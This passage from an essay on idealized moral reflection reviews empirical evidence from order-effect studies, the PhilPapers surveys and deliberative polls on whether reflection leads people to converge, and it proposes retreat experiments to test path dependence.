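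Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked a random half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection did change their views, since 39 per cent of them rated the two acts the same, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But it did not detectably reduce the effect of order. This is a weak test of reflection, because a minute and a half is very little time and nobody asked the participants to compare their two verdicts afterwards and revise them.

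The wording of a case mattered even more than its position. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone intervenes. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone. For this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent when they described how many would die. David Mandel has suggested that this may be rational, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. If so, the wording should have had the same effect on the second scenario each person read, but the answers there moved towards those given for the opposite wording.

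General principles may be less sensitive to order. In a 2012 study, the same two researchers found that order affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. They found no such effect in 2015, when philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59 per cent of the time if they had read the switch case first and 62 per cent if they had read it second. This helps a defender of convergence, because stable principles could eventually correct unstable verdicts about cases.

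Large order effects may also be uncommon. In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked philosophers up to 100 questions, including versions of the switch and pushing cases. Of those who were against pushing, about a third were also against flipping the switch if they had answered the pushing question first, but only about a sixth if they had answered it second. The organisers then checked every pair of questions for order effects, making 9,900 comparisons. Only two effects passed a test so strict that chance alone would produce about one. The questions in most pairs had little to do with each other, but besides the switch and pushing pair, the organisers had chosen nine pairs of related questions in advance, and none of those nine showed a clear effect.

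### Philosophers over eleven years

Philosophers spend careers on these questions, so their opinions give some idea of what longer reflection does. The 2020 survey was completed by 1,785 philosophers, 23 per cent of those invited. It asked which theory of ethics they accepted or leaned towards, and allowed more than one answer. Of those who answered, 37 per cent chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32 per cent chose deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they have the best results, and 31 per cent chose consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

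They agreed more on some particular questions. About three quarters thought capital punishment impermissible, and 77 per cent would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they liked. But they were divided on a question close to Ines's. About half favoured an environmental ethics that isn't centred on humans, and 42 per cent favoured one that is.

Some philosophers had also answered a similar survey in 2009, and PhilPapers compared their two sets of answers. Each row of the table counts the people who chose only that theory, except the last row, which counts everyone else.

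| Philosophers who answered both surveys | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Several theories, another view or no answer | 31.8% | 36.8% |

Over eleven years, the gap between the most and least popular of the three theories fell from 13.4 percentage points to 5, so these philosophers had not begun to converge on one theory. The figure in the last row may have grown partly because the 2020 survey made it easier to choose several theories.

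To track such changes across all the questions, the organisers calculated each answer's *swing*, which is how much its support rose or fell relative to the other answers to the same question. Among people who took both surveys, most swings were under two percentage points. Philosophers may rarely change their minds, or their changes may cancel out. If thirty deontologists became consequentialists and thirty consequentialists became deontologists, both swings would be zero. One of the larger swings was on the switch case, perhaps the most familiar in the subject. The share of these philosophers who would flip the switch fell from 74.8 per cent in 2009 to 67.4 per cent in 2020.

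Comparing specialists with other philosophers doesn't isolate the effect of extra reflection, because people choose what to specialize in. Among those who gave a definite answer, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Many of the specialists may have chosen the subject because they already believed in God.

These figures are evidence against the idea that ordinary professional reflection soon brings people to one moral theory, especially since most of the respondents had similar training. They are weaker evidence against Parfit's view, because he predicted agreement only under ideal conditions. They provide almost no evidence about whether Ines's own procedures would give the same result, because they compare different people.

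### Agreeing on what is at issue

People might also move closer together by talking. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, examined nine deliberative polls to find out what sort of agreement discussion produces. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey randomly chosen members of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups, question experts and policy makers, and then answer the survey again. The nine polls covered thirteen issues, such as how Texas should meet its need for electricity and whether Australia should replace the Queen with a president.

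People who disagree about the answer to a question may still agree about what is at issue. Suppose everyone lines up Ines's options by how much they intrude on the valley, from leaving it alone (C) to vets on foot (A) to vets who drive (B), and likes an option less the further it lies in either direction from their own favourite. Rankings that fit one line in this way are *single-peaked*. With three options and no ties, this means that nobody ranks the middle option last. The rankings from Ines's solitary reflection, debate and assembly fit the pattern, because none of them puts A last, yet B comes first in the ranking from debate and A comes first in the other two.

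Single-peaked rankings also keep majority preferences from forming a cycle. When an odd number of people have such rankings, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option by a majority. The majorities among Ines's three delegates did form a cycle, and no ordering of the options along a line could have made all three rankings single-peaked, because each delegate ranked a different option last.

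List and colleagues looked for the line that fitted the most participants and recorded the share it fitted. They also measured agreement about the answer itself, by what amounts to the chance that two participants picked at random have the same favourite. The table gives three of the thirteen issues.

| Issue | Share fitting one line, before and after | Chance of the same favourite, before and after |
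|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue between towns around New Haven | 0.52, 0.80 | 0.32, 0.31 |
| Electricity policy in one Texas poll | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.54, 0.28 |
| Australia's head of state | 0.83, 0.78 | 0.39, 0.48 |

Averaged over all thirteen issues, the share of participants whose preferences fit one line rose by about 10 percentage points, while the chance that two participants had the same favourite fell by nearly 5. Participants came to see the choices in more similar ways but agreed slightly less about what to choose. The option that would win by majority changed on eight of the thirteen issues, so participants were not simply repeating their earlier views.

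The gains came from issues that the public had thought little about. The three most prominent issues showed no gain on average, perhaps because people had already discussed them. The gains were also larger among participants who knew more by the end of the weekend, about 15 points compared with 5 for the rest. This is evidence against the idea that people were merely copying the rankings of politicians they liked, though it does not rule it out. In New Haven, half the participants discussed tax revenue first and half discussed the local airport first. In both groups, most or all of the gain on tax revenue came around the time they discussed it, which is good evidence that the discussion caused it.

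If Ines's procedures behaved like these participants, they might lead to a shared view of what is at stake in the valley but different values of *w*. That would help, because she could then treat the middle position as a compromise. But the middle depends on which procedures she counts, and it moves if she counts a second kind of debate. The procedures also might not lead to a shared ordering of the options along a line. Solitary reflection might lead her to see the choice as about how much to intrude, while the assembly sees it as about how much risk to take with the animals, and each view might order the options differently.

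### From a weekend to the limit

In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues use the term "full-consideration" attitudes for the attitudes people would have after unlimited reflection on unlimited information. These are close to what idealizing subjectivists want to know about. Many people believe that deliberation moves participants towards these attitudes, but researchers can't check this without knowing where unlimited reflection leads, and the surveys record only participants' attitudes before and after a weekend of deliberation.

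Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data do not show whether enough reflection would eliminate the effect of order. The effect might shrink by 1 per cent with every hour of reflection. A thousand hours would then almost eliminate it, but an extra minute would reduce it by less than a fiftieth of 1 per cent, which they could not have detected. Or it might halve over the first month and then stay the same for ever. Agreement among the philosophers would not have proved much about the limit either, since people who agree after eleven years may disagree after a thousand.

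Short studies are more useful against the claim that order obviously doesn't matter because any sensible person would correct for it. Specialists in ethics failed to correct for it on some of the best-known cases in their field. They may succeed eventually, but that is a prediction about longer reflection and needs evidence. People who expect path dependence to last likewise need evidence that these effects survive more than a few minutes of thought.

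### Testing several runs of one person's reflection

The best experiment would copy Ines, send each copy through a different procedure and compare the results. Gloor suggests that researchers could learn something even without copies by holding moral reflection retreats, surveying the participants beforehand, and stating in advance what the results should be if a given view of reflection is correct. The researchers could then check whether people who answered alike before the retreat also answered alike afterwards.

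The answers beforehand might fail to predict the answers afterwards because everyone reached the same view, or because each person arrived at a view by chance. To tell which happened, the organisers would also have to look at how widely the final answers varied.

| | First answers predict final answers | First answers don't predict final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers close together | Small traces of the starting points remain | People converge |
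| Final answers far apart | Starting points persist | Accidents or procedures decide |

To approximate having one person reflect several times, the organisers could pair people who gave almost identical answers to a long first survey and treat them as rough copies of each other. In some pairs, chosen at random, one partner would reflect alone while the other joined a debate. In others, both would follow the same procedure but read the material in opposite orders. In a third group, both would follow the same procedure in the same order, to show how far partners drift apart even when they are treated alike. Suppose partners in this third group ended 0.10 apart in the weight they gave to some value. If partners who followed different procedures ended 0.12 apart, the choice of procedure would have made little difference, but if they ended 0.30 apart, it would have mattered a great deal.

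Each participant could also follow both procedures, with one group reflecting alone for a month and then debating for a month, and another group doing the reverse. If the two groups ended with similar answers, the order of the procedures would not have mattered much over that period. The two procedures would not be independent runs, because each participant would remember the first month during the second.

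The organisers would also need people who answered the surveys without going on a retreat, since anyone may answer a moral question differently a few weeks later. And they would need several separate retreats. Luskin and colleagues note that critics of deliberation claim group discussion can make people's attitudes more alike, push them to extremes or let some members dominate. If everyone at one retreat agreed on 0.7 and everyone at another agreed on 0.3, the most likely cause would be that members of each group had influenced one another. Recruiting widely would matter too, because people who already belong to one movement might agree for reasons unrelated to reflection.

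The length of reflection matters most for the question about limits. If partners who followed different procedures were 0.30 apart after a weekend, 0.15 after a month and 0.08 after a year, a defender of convergence would have some evidence of a trend, but not of where it ends. If they were still 0.30 apart after a year, she would have to explain why more time would start to make a difference.
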